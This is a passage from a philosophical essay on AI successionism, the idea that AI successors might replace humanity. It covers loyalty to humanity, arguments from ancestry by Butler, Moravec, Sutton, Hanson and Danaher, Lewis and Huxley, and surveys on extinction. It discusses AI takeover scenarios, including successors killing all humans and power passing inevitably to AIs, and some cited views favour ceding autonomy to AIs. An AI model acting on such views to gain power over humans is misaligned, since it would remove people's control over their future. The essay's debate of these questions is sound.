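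The Superman case matters more to the question of succession than the dilemma does. If people put humans above pigs because humans are persons, that gives them no reason to put humans above successors who are also persons. Someone who eats pork and would run into a burning house to save a child hasn't shown any loyalty that bears on the choice between A and B. She would show it only if she sided with humans against a whole population of Supermen.

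### When the parallel holds

Loyalty to humanity could rest on either of two beliefs. One is that human interests matter more in themselves, so that even aliens ought to put humans first. The other is only that humans owe one another special consideration, as a father owes it to his daughter without thinking that she matters more than other girls. Jaquet calls this second belief *indexical speciesism*. Like evaluator-relative value, it ties a preference to the position of the person who has it.

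The belief that human interests matter more in themselves is parallel to racism if it rests only on ancestry or on what a being is made of. Someone who thinks a toothache is less bad merely because it occurs in silicon makes the same mistake as someone who thinks it is less bad because of the sufferer's race.

Indexical speciesism is harder to judge, because a racist could similarly claim that he doesn't think white people are superior and only loves his own. One thing wrong with him is that he uses this love to excuse denying people of other colours jobs, votes or medical care that they have as strong a claim to as anyone. Indexical speciesism is like racism when humans treat existing successors this way. The parallel fails if humans merely decide not to create successors, because then they aren't denying anything to anyone.

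One might object that an immigration policy can be racist even though it only determines who will join a population. But the people it turns away exist, and they can complain that officials judged them by their skin. Successors who are never created have no complaint, unless not creating someone can wrong them.

### Membership, conservation and final value

People who prefer humans don't all have the same reason, and their reasons lead to different verdicts on Futures B and C.

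Williams bases loyalty to humanity on membership of a group, which is usually compared to membership of a family. Such a tie gives reasons only to members. A father ought to look after his daughter in a way that her classmates' parents need not, and likewise successors have no reason of this kind to protect humans. In Future C, membership requires humans to defend one another, but it doesn't explain what the killers did wrong, since they may have been loyal to their own kind. In Future B, membership doesn't seem to require anything. The last humans look after each other, nobody abandons a relative, and a couple who decide not to have children don't betray their family. So membership permits people to choose A without first proving that it is better, but it also permits them to choose B.

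The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argued that people who value something have reason to keep that particular thing, even if they could replace it with something better. For example, a museum that burned a good painting whenever somebody offered it a slightly better one would not treasure its paintings. Cohen accepted that other considerations could outweigh this reason, but he thought that a somewhat better replacement was not enough. He also thought that people can value things for their personal connections. He had used the same eraser since he became a lecturer, and he would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for an exact copy.

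No one in B is replaced before her time, but B ends the languages, songs, jokes and quarrels that people have handed down for thousands of years. Cohen's argument gives a reason to keep them going even if the successors would produce better ones. Unlike the appeal to membership, this reason applies to everyone. The successors in C would have had reason to preserve humanity, just as people who aren't Egyptian have reason to preserve the pyramids. The argument requires people to give some weight to humanity's continued existence, but it doesn't establish how much, and B contains sixteen times as much welfare as A. It also favors whatever already exists, so a thousand years into B, a follower of Cohen would refuse to dismantle the successors to bring back humans, even if humans turned out to be slightly better.

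Johann Frick, in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), argues that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for individual people. He mentions its capacities for language, rational thought, morality, art and science. He thinks the right response to this value is to help humanity survive, not to create as many humans as possible. If he is right, everyone has a reason to regret the end of humanity in B, and a reason to prevent C besides the killing of 10 billion people. But someone who accepts his argument could welcome a version of B in which a few million humans remained, since that might be enough for humanity to survive.

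But the successors in B may have every capacity on Frick's list, and if only the capacities matter, nothing of final value is lost when humanity ends. Frick's supporters can reply that two things may be valuable for the same reasons without either being a substitute for the other. Spanish has great poetry, but that wouldn't make it all right for Portuguese to die out. If so, one thing of final value is lost in B and another is gained, and final value alone doesn't determine whether to prefer A or B. Anyone who thinks that final value *requires* people to choose A has to add something, such as Cohen's preference for what already exists.

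In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler starts from people's existing attachments. He argues that people love humanity and want it to survive, and that much of what they value, such as music and scholarship, needs later generations to carry it on. He had earlier imagined a world where everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He thought many people there would lose heart because much of what they do depends on others coming after them. Future B resembles that world, except that successors come afterwards. A historian in B could still write for readers in the next century, so she would keep some reasons to work. But if she loved humanity itself, the successors would not console her. Scheffler's reasons permit a preference for humans, and may even require it of people with these attachments, but they have less force for a successionist without them.

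### Panickssery's appeal to family

In 2025 the AI researcher Nina Panickssery rejected successionism because she prefers her own kind, a preference she believes biology gave her. She did not claim that only biological humans have value, and agreed that this would be hard to justify. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists ask people to deny such feelings altogether.

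She would accept very gradual improvement if each generation endorsed the next, and she compares this to how humans evolved from apes. She contrasts this kind of change with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. She would also support building a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly certain anyway.

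One commenter replied that people also have an inborn desire to hurt those who oppose them, and that they rightly try to suppress it. A person who has a drive still has to decide whether to endorse it, so biology alone can't justify Panickssery's preference. She may well endorse it on reflection, though, as most parents endorse their love for their children. The same commenter thought that people might one day love certain successors more than they love other humans, but would want to meet them first.

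The example of her relatives is also a better argument against C than against B. Killing or sterilising people against their will wrongs them no matter who replaces them, but nobody does this in B.

Another commenter raised a problem for her test of gradual change. He had changed so much between 2010 and 2025 that his younger self would have been horrified, and he had fought the changes for months, but he now fully endorsed them. If only later approval counts, almost any change could pass, including one that produced machines that were very satisfied with themselves. But human evolution fails a test that requires earlier approval, because the apes we evolved from never had the chance to approve it.

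### Defending humanity without giving reasons

An essay on the forum LessWrong treats successionism as an ideology that grew out of San Francisco culture and technical people's love of mathematical perfection. The essay describes a walker in a forest who meets a "forest successionist", who asks what is so good about forests. For every feature the walker names, the forest successionist offers plastic plants that have more of it. The walker is right to refuse, because nobody can list everything she values about a forest, let alone about love or happiness. The essay proposes a kind of territoriality, in which people defend their own existence and their descendants without having to prove that this is optimal.

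A commenter complained that plastic plants make the forest successionist too easy to refute. He described a forest of giant trees with soil and worms high in their branches, peaches and walnuts to eat, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and no mosquitoes. He would gladly swap some existing forests for it, but not all. The essay gives people good reason to distrust any short list of what matters, but that distrust is no reason to think nothing could be better than what they have.

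The same commenter's more serious objection was that if people may pursue their goals without justifying them, so may the founders of AI companies and the machines, which could claim the whole reachable universe as their territory. The most powerful side, probably the machines, would then win. A defender of territoriality could add that everyone must respect everyone else's territory, but this is a general moral principle that she would have to justify to the machines as well as to humans.

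A third reader felt no more attachment to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. An appeal to loyalty gives such a person no reason to choose A, unless she can be led to feel more attached to the humans or has a duty to humanity that doesn't depend on attachment.

### What loyalty can justify

Loyalty to humanity is easiest to justify before any successors exist. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that people have no obligation to create beings with a higher moral status than their own. The needs of such beings would take precedence over human needs, and people can avoid creating those needs by not creating the beings. Someone who judges outcomes by total welfare will disagree, but someone with a person-affecting view can choose A without giving humans much extra weight.

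Once successors exist and can suffer, loyal humans have to consider them too. Savulescu thinks that moral status comes in degrees and that beings with greater mental powers have a stronger right to live. According to Grau, Savulescu concludes that people might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Savulescu adds that humans facing death could still rationally resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be *morally* justified. Someone who believes in a right not to be killed can say that it is, at least in C, without appealing to self-interest or loyalty.

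Singer answered Williams more bluntly, arguing that if a wise and fair judge found that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, people should reject the instinct to defend their tribe and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right". But someone who resisted could say the same, because defending humanity might be right if W. D. Ross was correct that people have special duties to those they are bound to. Singer's condition is also stricter than anything in B, where humanity makes way for greater happiness rather than to prevent a disaster.

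The comparison with families suggests limits on what loyalty permits. A mother may pay for her daughter's violin lessons while strangers go hungry, and if two children are drowning, she may save her own first. But she may not take a stranger's kidney to save her daughter, and if she is a judge, she may not try her daughter's case. In the same way, humans would be allowed to go on having children and speaking their own languages, even if successors would get more happiness out of the same land. But humans would not be allowed to own conscious successors, experiment on them or switch them off for convenience.

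Emergencies are harder to judge. Suppose a flood threatens a town of 100 people and a building that houses conscious successors, and rescuers can save only one. If each human counts as much as two successors, the rescuers should go to the town unless the building houses more than 200. Nobody has a principled way of choosing that ratio, but it should probably be lower for officials than for parents. If a coastguard let a hundred strangers drown to save his son, people might sympathise with him, but he would lose his job. Governments and companies will make many of the decisions about successors, and their role is more like an official's than a parent's.

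The successors may also be loyal to their own kind. Williams thought that if humans and aliens were too different to live together, the best they could do might be to agree to live apart and not attack each other. Humans who believed that loyalty to humanity allowed them to use weaker minds as property would have a poor case for asking stronger minds for such an agreement.

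## Arguments from ancestry and history

Comparing loyalty to humanity with love for one's family assumes successors would be strangers. Some writers think machines would be more like humanity's children. If so, family feeling might count in favour of Future B, since most parents hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did.

### From Butler to Sutton

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler applied the theory to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, treated all machines as descendants of the lever. He argued that watches had evolved from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that the useless knob under the bowl of his pipe was a rudimentary organ, left over from a flat base that once kept the hot bowl off the table.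 In his account, humans acted as natural selection by choosing the machines that served them best. He asked what creature would one day replace humans as ruler of the Earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler expected these machine successors to be better than humans, with no greed, jealousy or guilty conscience. They would keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs, and would treat them kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new machines. Butler noticed that machines would need humans less once they could reproduce by themselves. He then called for "war to the death" against every machine. He was probably half joking, and he later reused the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machines. But his position is consistent, because someone can believe that machines will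 grow out of human inventions and become morally superior to humans, and still want to stop them.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was much happier about the prospect in *Mind Children* (1988). Human culture still depends on human bodies, Moravec wrote, but machines do more every year to maintain it. Once they can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. He called this a "genetic takeover", a term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that life began with clay crystals and that carbon-based molecules later took over heredity. Moravec expected humans to fade away like elderly parents whose children have left to seek their fortunes. But elderly parents die whether or not they have children, whereas humanity can continue for as long as people want human children and the planet supports them.

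Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. He set out his reasons for expecting succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
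3. They won't stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AIs or to humans enhanced by AI. The fourth step, that the most intelligent beings gain power over time, is open to doubt, since mathematicians rarely run countries. But differences in intelligence between humans are small, and humans do decide what happens to chimpanzees. Even if all four steps are right, they only predict who will have power, and Sutton grants that the result could be good or bad.

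Sutton's *The future of AI* suggests that if AI is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, people should embrace it with courage and pride. He told Patel that the universe had gone from dust to stars, planets and life, and was now producing designed minds. But a later stage of the universe isn't necessarily a reason for pride, since physicists also expect one in which the stars burn out. Even if an event is inevitable, people may be able to delay it or make it less bad.

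Sutton also said that it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as something alien and horrifying. This weakens the argument from ancestry, because people can't justify choosing to call the machines their children by saying that the machines are their children. Adoption is also a choice that creates real duties, but a couple needs some reason to adopt and can't adopt on behalf of their neighbours.

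Patel replied that kinship wouldn't reassure him anyway. The Nazis were human, and people would worry about handing over power if they knew the next generation would be Nazis. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that Sutton thinks it may one day be desirable, even necessary, to grant advanced AIs autonomy. Parents grant autonomy to their grown children, but as Patel pointed out, they first try to raise them to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

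### Hanson's general theory of descendants

The economist Robin Hanson presents the most general form of the argument from ancestry in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He claims that evolved things are reliably wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent toward their descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AIs as descendants.

Critics tell Hanson that AIs can't be descendants because they have no human DNA. He replies that "descendant" is a technical term in a general theory of Darwinian selection, and that selection on DNA is only a special case. In this theory, selection favours anything that tends to cause similar things to exist later, if those things have the same tendency, and the later things are its descendants. It can have descendants by creating new things, by making existing things more like itself, or by lasting, since its own later versions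 count. A childless baker whose neighbours copy her bread, and teach others to copy it, has descendants in this sense. Hanson thinks that culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years.

Hanson accepts some odd consequences of his view. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically that person's descendants too, though not very valuable ones, because they share almost nothing with the person and friction soon stops them. A computer virus that can vary its copies may have a much longer line of descendants. A novelist's descendants include her novel, the writers it influences, and their novels.

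Hanson argues that descendants deserve more indulgence if they inherit more of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants, and are likely to reproduce and spread in many circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these criteria. They are already inheriting nearly everything they can from human culture, and they may often have bodies similar to ours. He regards DNA as a temporary way of encoding human traits.

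Animals indulge their young less reliably than he suggests. A cod lays millions of eggs and will eat young cod. Where parental care evolves, it relies on cues that can mislead. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick much bigger than itself because the chick begs in the right way. Someone who feels tenderness towards a charming machine could be making the same mistake, so her feeling doesn't show that the machine is her heir.

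Descendants can also be rivals. In 1658 the Mughal prince Aurangzeb took the throne from his father, Shah Jahan, and locked him in a fort for the rest of his life. He also had two brothers executed. By Hanson's criteria, the successors in Future C do very badly because they kill everyone, and so destroy all of humanity's other descendants. The successors in Future B do much better because humans dwindle by choice.

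Several readers of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* raised a more basic objection, that people love particular humans and the traits humans share, and rarely care about descendants merely because they are descendants. One reader complained that Hanson had stretched a biological term without explaining why anyone should care about the things he had added to it. Hanson can define the word as he likes, but the feelings people have about their descendants in the ordinary sense don't automatically extend to everything in his definition, and nobody has them for the pebbles. He could answer that AIs resemble humans far more than pebbles do, but then the reason to care about AIs would be their resemblance to us, which would matter just as much in an alien that had no connection with us.

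### Does inheriting a culture make someone a child?

Adoption suggests that Hanson is right about DNA. Parents who adopt a baby pass on their language, their jokes and their ideas of decency, and few people would deny that they are the child's real parents. A sperm donor passes on half his genes, yet may owe the child very little.

But adoptive parents do more than pass on a culture. They take responsibility for a child who needs them, and they come to love that child in particular. A student in Lagos who learns all of Shakespeare's plays by heart inherits a great deal from him, but she isn't his child and has no claim to his property.

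Cultural heirs can also be enemies. The Romans learned much of their philosophy, drama and sculpture from the Greeks. In 146 BC a Roman army sacked the Greek city of Corinth, killed most of the men it found and sold the women and children into slavery. Knowing that Romans would read Homer for centuries might have been some comfort to Corinthians who loved his poems, but it would not have made the Romans their children or excused the massacre.

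In B, less is still lost if the successors keep human songs and finish human proofs than if they delete everything. How much less depends on what they do with the inheritance. A machine may be able to recite every lullaby without wanting to comfort a child, just as a historian can understand fascism without being a fascist. An AI that has learned about human values from human writing has inherited them only if it also cares about the things they concern.

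Nina Panickssery's story about chimps and llamas combines two factors. The llamas, which the chimps raised for meat, are not the chimps' offspring, and they sterilise the chimps against their will. If the chimps instead stopped breeding by choice, and the llamas had learned everything they know from them, the llamas would be the chimps' descendants in Hanson's sense and nobody would have wronged the chimps. Panickssery could still object that a chimp has reason to want chimps in the future, but that objection appeals to a preference for one's own kind, which cultural inheritance doesn't address.

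Biological kinship would not guarantee the chimps a better future either. Humans and chimps share ancestors who lived several million years ago, but humans have kept some chimps in laboratories and cleared the forests where others lived. If those ancestors could have compared humans with the story's morally good llamas, they might have preferred to leave the planet to the llamas.

### Danaher's artificial offspring

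John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, bases his argument on resemblance instead of genes. He defines *artificial offspring* as beings that people construct, with minds and values much like ours but bodies less prone to disease. They need not start out as children or have parents. His model is Lal, the daughter whom the android Data builds in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*.

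Danaher takes the first step of his argument from Samuel Scheffler:

1. The lives that continue after we die, which he calls the *collective afterlife*, are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. People have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to preserve whatever gives their lives meaning.
3. So they have reason to make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological ones to provide a collective afterlife of the kind that sustains meaning.
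5. So people have reason to create artificial offspring.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Scheffler imagines a world where everyone is infertile and people grieve for the loss of future generations with whom they have no personal connection. Danaher infers that people want somebody to share their values and continue their science and art, and that genes are not what matters. Machines might carry these on better than humans because they could work without tiring and survive journeys to other stars after the Sun has made the Earth uninhabitable. Making them would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy and spare the offspring inherited diseases.

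To test whether people would care about such heirs, Danaher adapts another of Scheffler's cases. In his version, the next generation consists entirely of artificial beings, and a catastrophe wipes them out thirty days after you die. He expects people to despair about as much as they would if the catastrophe killed humans. They might, but people can be horrified by the deaths of beings they don't regard as heirs. The infertility case is a better test because nobody in it dies early. Suppose you learned that the artificial generation would live out its time happily and then make no more of its kind. If this would make your own work seem pointless, you have accepted the machines as heirs. Danaher doesn't try this version, and many people might feel only mild regret.

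He is also too quick to set aside doubts about consciousness. He says we can only infer other people's experiences from what they do, so we should treat machines the same way. But other people also have brains like ours, and we don't have that additional evidence for robots.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support replacement. Danaher claims only that people have a reason to create artificial offspring, not that they ought to, all things considered, and he wants to leave the biological path open. Suppose the human line has an 80 per cent chance of lasting another ten thousand years, the artificial line has a 90 per cent chance, and their fates are independent. If people keep both, the chance that at least one survives is 98 per cent (1 − 0.2 × 0.1). If they give up the human line, as in B, it falls to 90 per cent. Giving up the human line makes sense on these grounds only if keeping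 it would endanger the artificial one.

Danaher also says that artificial offspring should be at most slightly more capable than humans, because very different minds might stop caring about human projects. This limit would exclude the superintelligences that Sutton expects and Daniel Faggella hopes for.

### Could some AIs be "some of us"?

People who warn that AI may kill "us all" rarely explain who "we" are. Andrea Sauchelli asks in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* whether "we" could include some AIs. If so, we might not be extinct in a world where only AIs survived.

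The answer depends on what kind of thing a person is. According to *animalism*, each of us is a human organism, so no silicon machine could be one of us. According to the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind, which survives through a chain of memories and intentions like the one Erler considered. Many people find this plausible because they think that if surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, she would go with it. Some supporters of this approach believe a mind like ours needs living tissue, which would exclude ordinary computers. Others think it needs only the right organisation, in which case a superintelligence could be one of us.

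Animalists can extend "us" to include species that evolve from ours, but they still face a difficult case. Suppose pollution forced everyone to gradually replace their bodies with artificial parts until only their brains were left. Sauchelli thinks an animalist would have to call this extinction. Yet the same people would apparently keep their memories and go back to work.

The psychological approach handles this case better, but it supports successionists less than they might hope. It explains how one person survives from one year to the next. A newly built AI doesn't continue anybody's memories, so no human survives by being replaced with it. If having the right sort of mind is enough to make an AI one of us, then an intelligent alien might count too, even one that had come to kill us. The approach gives more support to people who hope to move their own minds into computers, because they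 might survive the move.

Sauchelli doubts that current AIs belong to "us", because he isn't convinced that a digital system can have the kind of consciousness that makes us what we are. He adds that an AI outside the group could still deserve moral concern, as some animals do. If so, deciding who belongs to "us" doesn't settle whose interests count.

### Would our ancestors have condemned us?

Another argument from history is about values. A devout villager in the Europe of 1300 would probably have been appalled by modern life, with its divorces, its interest-bearing loans and its tolerance of heretics. Most people today think that he would have been wrong. The argument then goes:

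1. Our ancestors would have condemned many of our values.
2. They would have been mistaken.
3. We stand in the same relation to our successors as our ancestors did to us.
4. So if we condemn our successors' values, that is little evidence that they are bad.

Step 2 is true only of some values. The villager might also have condemned factory farms and bombs that destroy whole cities, and many people today would agree with him. His mixed record as a judge of the future is a reason to be humble about our own verdicts. But if humans are too limited to tell that an alien future is bad, they are also too limited to tell that it is good, so Sutton's pride in the machines is as doubtful as anyone else's horror at them.

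People who say they will accept whatever values the future brings may not have imagined enough possibilities. In a review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), Scott Alexander complained that they tend to picture values slightly more progressive than their own. He mentioned a science-fiction story about an otherwise ordinary future in which rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author. They would have had no reason to object if they were really willing to accept any change in values.

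Step 3 leaves out how values change. In the nineteenth century, many Japanese people took up Western clothes, science and law, argued about which to adopt, and kept much of what they had. In Canada, officials took Indigenous children from their families and put them in boarding schools whose staff punished them for speaking their own languages. Both processes made grandchildren very different from their grandparents. The Canadian schools would have been wrong even if every pupil had grown up preferring English, because the pupils and their parents had no say.

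Not everyone in the Japanese example chose freely either, since the government imposed many of the reforms. In real history, each generation endorses some changes and has others forced on it. But the distinction still matters when we compare the villager's descendants with our successors. His grandchildren lived with him, argued with him and kept some of his beliefs, and their own grandchildren did the same. If a company builds minds with new values in a few years and they take over, no such chain of generations connects us to them. A slow version of B could come closer to this, if humans and successors lived together for centuries and influenced each other.

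### Lewis on making later minds

No child consents to her upbringing, so one might object that every generation imposes its values on the next. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis offered a way to tell education from domination. In the older kind of education, he wrote, teachers treated pupils as grown birds treat young ones when they teach them to fly. In the newer kind, they were more like poultry-keepers, who shape young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Grown birds have to fly too, just as a father who teaches his daughter to be honest is bound by the same rule, and she can hold him to it when he lies.

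Lewis thought that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others. He argued that if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later generations would be weaker, even with wonderful machines, because their makers would have decided in advance how they would use those machines. He called these makers the "Conditioners" and expected them to be a small minority of their own generation. He thought that once they had rejected every inherited moral standard, they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

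Sutton expects humanity's great achievement to be the move from *replication*, in which parents produce children they don't fully understand, to *design*, in which makers understand what they make and can change it at will. If he is right, Lewis's warning applies. Whoever designs the first superintelligence may shape every later mind, including the humans whom machines educate. Sutton says change should be voluntary, but later minds can hardly refuse the values someone built into them.

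Lewis's point also counts against some defenders of humanity, because engineers who permanently fix human values in a machine are Conditioners too. Their approach is one side of the dilemma between locking values in and letting them drift. The engineers could reduce the problem by giving machines only standards they accept for themselves, and by leaving the machines able to criticise how their makers apply those standards.

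Developers may also have less power than Lewis feared, since they often can't predict what the systems they train will do. But a successor that got its values by accident during training would be no freer than one whose maker chose them, and there would be even less reason to expect its values to be good.

### Huxley on the survival of the fittest

Hanson and Sutton both describe succession as the next step in a long process. In his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics", T. H. Huxley, the biologist who had done most to defend Darwin in public, warned against drawing moral conclusions from such processes. People took "fittest" in "survival of the fittest" to mean "best", but which organisms are fittest depends on their surroundings. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, Huxley said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. They would survive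 because they could stand the cold, which would not make them better than oak trees.

Huxley applied the same reasoning to conduct. Some of his contemporaries hoped to base ethics on evolution because moral feelings had evolved. He agreed that they had, but replied that immoral feelings had evolved too, and that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Evolution could explain how both came about without giving a reason to prefer one to the other. Huxley thought moral progress had usually meant resisting the struggle for existence, for example by helping people who would otherwise have died.

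Hanson's fourth criterion is that descendants deserve more indulgence if they are likely to reproduce and spread widely. This faces the same objection as Page's forecast that the best would win. A parent, for example, doesn't love a sickly son less because he will probably have no children.

But Huxley didn't show that whatever evolution favours is bad. A winner may also be kind and wise, and Huxley thought that sympathy itself had evolved. His argument doesn't favour humans either, because they too came to rule the Earth by competing successfully, and that doesn't show that they deserve to keep ruling it.

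### Why approval by survivors is weak evidence

If successors replaced humanity, they would probably be glad they had. They might look back on B, or even on C, as humans look back on the extinction of the dinosaurs. Their gladness could easily be taken as evidence that the replacement was good, since only they would be in a position to know.

But almost any victor would approve of its own victory. The successors would owe their existence to it and would judge it by the values that prevailed. Anyone who would have objected would be dead or would never have been born. If Nazi Germany had conquered the world and kept it, schoolchildren would now be learning that the conquest was a blessing, and most would believe it.

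Such approval is weak evidence that succession was good. Suppose that before the event you think succession is as likely to be good as bad, and that successors would approve of it with a probability of 99 per cent if it was good and 95 per cent if it was bad. Learning that they approve raises the probability that it was good from 50 per cent to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51 per cent.

Successors' regret would be much stronger evidence than their approval. On the same numbers, their disapproval would lower the probability that succession was good to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 17 per cent. In 2008 the Australian parliament apologised for policies under which officials took Aboriginal children from their families. Most of its members came from the side that had won the continent, so their condemnation is stronger evidence than their pride would have been.

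When people today say that the villager of 1300 was wrong to condemn them, they are judging by the values that replaced his. Their confidence is weak evidence that he was wrong unless they can give him reasons he could have understood. They probably can for religious tolerance, since he knew that being burned hurts and that people will say anything to avoid it. If successors could give humans similarly understandable reasons to prefer a future without people, those reasons would deserve a hearing regardless of which side had won.

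## Surveys and experiments: how people and AI models judge such futures

Psychologists have asked people how bad the end of humanity would be, and why. Other researchers have put similar choices to AI models, which are the closest thing to a non-human judge that anyone can question today.

### The last fifth of humanity

Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank peace best and extinction worst. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the smaller war or the one between the two wars. He expected most people to say the former, but he chose the latter because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time.

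Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess. They asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They had lowered Parfit's figure to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable. If 8 billion people are alive, the step from the first outcome to the second adds 6.4 billion deaths, and the step from the second to the third adds 1.6 billion, so anyone who only counts deaths will call the first step worse. The researchers classed a participant as finding extinction *uniquely bad* if she thought the second step was worse.

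They randomly gave 1,251 British participants one of five versions of the question, and later repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras: it kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
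| Sterilisation: it leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder: as in the plain version, with a request to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future: if humanity survives, it goes on to a long future without war, crime or sadness | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. But people who choose the first step need not hold Torres's equivalence view, on which nothing is lost beyond what happens to the victims. They may believe there is a further loss but think it matters less than the 4.8 billion extra deaths in the first step.

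Nobody dies early in the sterilisation version, so it comes closest to Future B, in which humans dwindle by choice. Removing the deaths doubled the British share. The American share also rose, but chance could explain so small an increase. Most participants in both countries still thought the first step was worse, perhaps because they were thinking of all the couples who wanted children and could no longer have them. If so, their objection doesn't apply to B, where people choose to have none.

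Schubert and colleagues chose zebras because they expected people to feel less for animal victims and so to pay more attention to the species. The result is consistent with that explanation, but it may also reflect that people learn from childhood to see the extinction of an animal species as a special kind of loss and are not taught to think of humans that way.

The description of a very good future had the largest effect, which suggests that many people care about what would have come later once somebody describes it to them. This makes it harder to use the experiment to defend humanity against successors, because if what is lost is a long and happy future, the successors in B could supply one. That description was also the only one to mention that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some participants may have been reacting to that, and successors might preserve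 both. Telling participants that happy machines would carry on after the last human would help to show whether people care that the future is human or only that it is good.

The researchers also gave the plain version to people who considered reducing the risk of extinction and similar disasters their most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 (86 per cent) found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 37 per cent in a sample of Oxford students. The comparison can't show whether the belief led them to the work or the reverse.

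Participants who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might adopt this view if they thought harder. But doing well on such a test doesn't make someone an expert on the value of humanity, and Parfit and Torres, who have both thought about extinction for years, disagree with each other.

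In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called human extinction bad. The same people rated, from 1 to 7, whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and their average was 4.45, barely above the midpoint. The total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, implies that the world does get better. A successionist who relies on that view therefore can't assume that ordinary people share her premise.

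### People who don't think extinction is bad

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese whether it would be good, bad or neither if humans went extinct within about a century. In two American samples, 69 and 66 per cent said it would be bad, as did 70 per cent in China. Another 21 to 27 per cent said neither, and 6 to 9 per cent said good.

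Nearly a third of the participants didn't call human extinction bad, even though most of those who explained what they had pictured described a catastrophe with great suffering. Those who didn't call it bad weren't necessarily successionists. Someone may welcome extinction to protect the rainforest, or because they agree with Benatar that being born is always a harm. The percentages are rough because the samples were of between 143 and 251 people from online panels.

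The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. They also tended to think a painless extinction would be bad, though less so. Future B doesn't involve that pain, and successors might continue the progress. Whether successors could satisfy the duty depends on whether "future generations" must be human.

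People's opinions about how much extinction matters depended heavily on how the question was asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society, 63 per cent agreed. Another group of respondents ranked eight issues, and reducing this risk came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

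The researchers also tried to change people's minds. They asked some participants how probable the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it should come first. Those participants then set a lower threshold for human extinction, with a median of 9.5 per cent instead of 20, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. In another experiment, participants spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its value, which didn't change their priorities either. People use the same kind of multiplication if they accept B because a small chance of 100 billion happy successors outweighs a certainty of humans. These results suggest that explaining this reasoning won't persuade many others.

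### Humans first

Extinction studies don't show whether people prefer humans because of what humans can do or because they are human. Lucius Caviola and his colleagues tested this by comparing humans with animals in "Humans First" (2022), which reports six studies with 2,217 participants. Most participants prioritized humans even when told that the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities. Other things being equal, participants still gave more weight to the individual with the more advanced mind.

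This is evidence against Shelly Kagan's suggestion that most people aren't speciesists and merely give priority to persons. Kagan could reply that it is hard to believe in a chimpanzee cleverer than a human, so participants may have kept picturing an ordinary one. A study of conscious machines would have the same problem, because participants who doubt that a machine can feel anything might ignore an instruction to assume that it does.

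Many participants also thought that every individual should put its own species first. Caviola and his colleagues call this *species-relativism*, and it resembles the belief that humans merely owe one another special consideration. Others seemed to think that humans have greater value in an absolute sense.

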